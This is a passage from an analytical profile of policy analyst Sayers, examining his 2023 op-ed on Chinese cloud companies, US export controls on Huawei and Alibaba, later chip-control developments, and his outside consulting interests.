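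Jin reported in *Event Summary* for the Institute for China-America Studies that Sayers called the order a solid first step. He acknowledged that some would be disappointed that it left out biotechnology, large batteries and critical minerals, but said it was now up to Congress whether to add more sectors. He praised the administration and Congress for consulting industry since the previous winter, and wanted to see how businesses, Congress and Beijing would react.

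Sayers approved of setting up the system but, in Jin's account, did not say whether Congress should expand it. Jin paraphrased the speakers rather than providing a transcript, so Sayers may have said more.

### Chinese cloud companies

Three months later he took a much firmer line. In The Hill's *Don't let China take over the cloud*, Montgomery and Sayers (2023) warned that Chinese companies could overtake American ones in cloud computing (renting out computing power and storage over the internet) within years rather than decades. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, had also written with Sayers about Pacific defence in 2020.

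They worried mainly that countries relying on Chinese cloud networks would build their systems to Chinese standards and find it harder to leave, and that Beijing could obtain customers' data without their consent, because China's intelligence laws require its companies to cooperate with government requests.

Most of their evidence concerned growth:

- Chinese cloud companies already operated in Britain, Japan, Australia, the Philippines and South Korea.
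- In Southeast Asia, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent ran more availability zones (separate clusters of data centres) than Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
- In Latin America, Chinese cloud companies were growing by more than 60 percent a year, and the number of Huawei's cloud customers doubled in 2021.
- Government subsidies let these companies undercut their rivals, and Huawei could add cloud services to 5G networks it had already built.

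This shows that Chinese companies were expanding quickly, but it does not prove that the American lead was in danger. A company with few customers can double that number and still be small, and a count of availability zones does not measure how much computing each one provides. The article gives no figures for market share, which would have been the most useful test. It also gives no example of Beijing taking a foreign customer's data from a cloud provider. Under a 2018 law, American authorities can order US companies to hand over data stored abroad, so a foreign government would have to compare the two countries' legal protections.

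Montgomery and Sayers called the Commerce Department's latest export controls a good first step, but wanted the department to go further with "tightening of entity listing" for Huawei and Alibaba. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The article does not explain what tightening would involve. Huawei had been on the list since 2019, so it could mean refusing more licences, while Alibaba was not on it and would have to be added. A listing makes it harder for Huawei to buy the American chips and software it needs to provide its services, but does not by itself stop a foreign customer, such as a ministry in Peru, from renting them.

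They devoted more space to helping American providers compete. They asked the Biden administration for a national cloud strategy, and Congress for money to make graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, at home or in reliable countries nearby. They wanted Washington to negotiate an agreement with allies on trusted cloud providers, train officials in developing countries to write buying rules that favour them, and press development banks to help pay their running costs. They also wanted it to oppose foreign laws that require companies to keep data inside a country, where these push out American providers. American companies would have to enter some markets that were strategically important but not very profitable. These proposals went well beyond the research funding Sayers had called for in 2019.

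The most serious objection to the restrictions is that they may have helped create the competitor they were meant to weaken. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argues that Biden's chip controls strengthened Huawei at home and helped it expand its AI and cloud business in poorer countries. China responded with more than $150 billion in subsidies and a drive to make its own chips. According to RealClearWorld, American companies also lose sales and the research money those sales provide, while foreign competitors take their place.

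The timing counts against part of Erwin's argument. Huawei's cloud business in Latin America doubled in 2021, before the chip controls of October 2022, so those controls cannot have caused that growth. But Montgomery and Sayers gave the objection some support when they opened their article by writing that Huawei had reinvented itself as a cloud provider after the American campaign against its 5G business. If that campaign pushed Huawei into cloud services, a second one might push it into another product. Their proposals to support American providers partly answer this, because customers would have an alternative whatever Huawei did next. Their case for tighter listing is weaker, since they did not explain why it would work better this time.

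### AI chips and cloud access since 2025

American policy has since gone further in some respects. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach US export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese May Have Gained Export Control Leverage Over US, Expert Says* (2025). Such a warning could directly deter Huawei's foreign customers, unlike an ordinary listing.

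Enforcement has been difficult. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) cites a Justice Department indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee was preparing to consider several export control bills, including one aimed at chipmaking machines already in China. (FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the think tank where Montgomery works, favours stronger controls.)

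Sayers's remarks in Beacon's 2025 announcements do not address Nvidia's sales to China, Chinese companies' access to American cloud services or AI safety. In January he congratulated Kanapathy on the White House job, and in October he said that companies needed Cooper's expertise as competition with China intensified. His position on all three issues is therefore unclear. The 2023 article does not settle it, because someone who wants tighter rules for Huawei and Alibaba could support or oppose selling Nvidia chips to other Chinese buyers.

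### Outside interests

The cloud article identifies Sayers only as a nonresident fellow at AEI, although he was also a managing director at Beacon. His Beacon role was relevant to readers because he was asking the government to support American cloud companies and tighten export controls while his employer sold technology policy advice to clients it did not name. New rules also tend to increase demand for such advice, whichever companies they help or hurt.

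No public record shows that a client had a stake in the article or paid for it. Sayers also didn't hide his job at Beacon. His Beacon biography mentions AEI, and CNAS listed both posts when it advertised the investment event in August 2023. It isn't clear from the byline alone who chose its wording, or whether The Hill or AEI asked him to disclose other work.

His earlier record helps only a little in judging whether the job influenced his views. He was writing about China's navy and calling for stronger defences against it years before he joined Beacon. But he was already at the firm when he argued for federal research money in 2019, so his later consistency on technology does not rule out an influence. Printing both affiliations, as CNAS had done three months earlier, would have been the simplest remedy.
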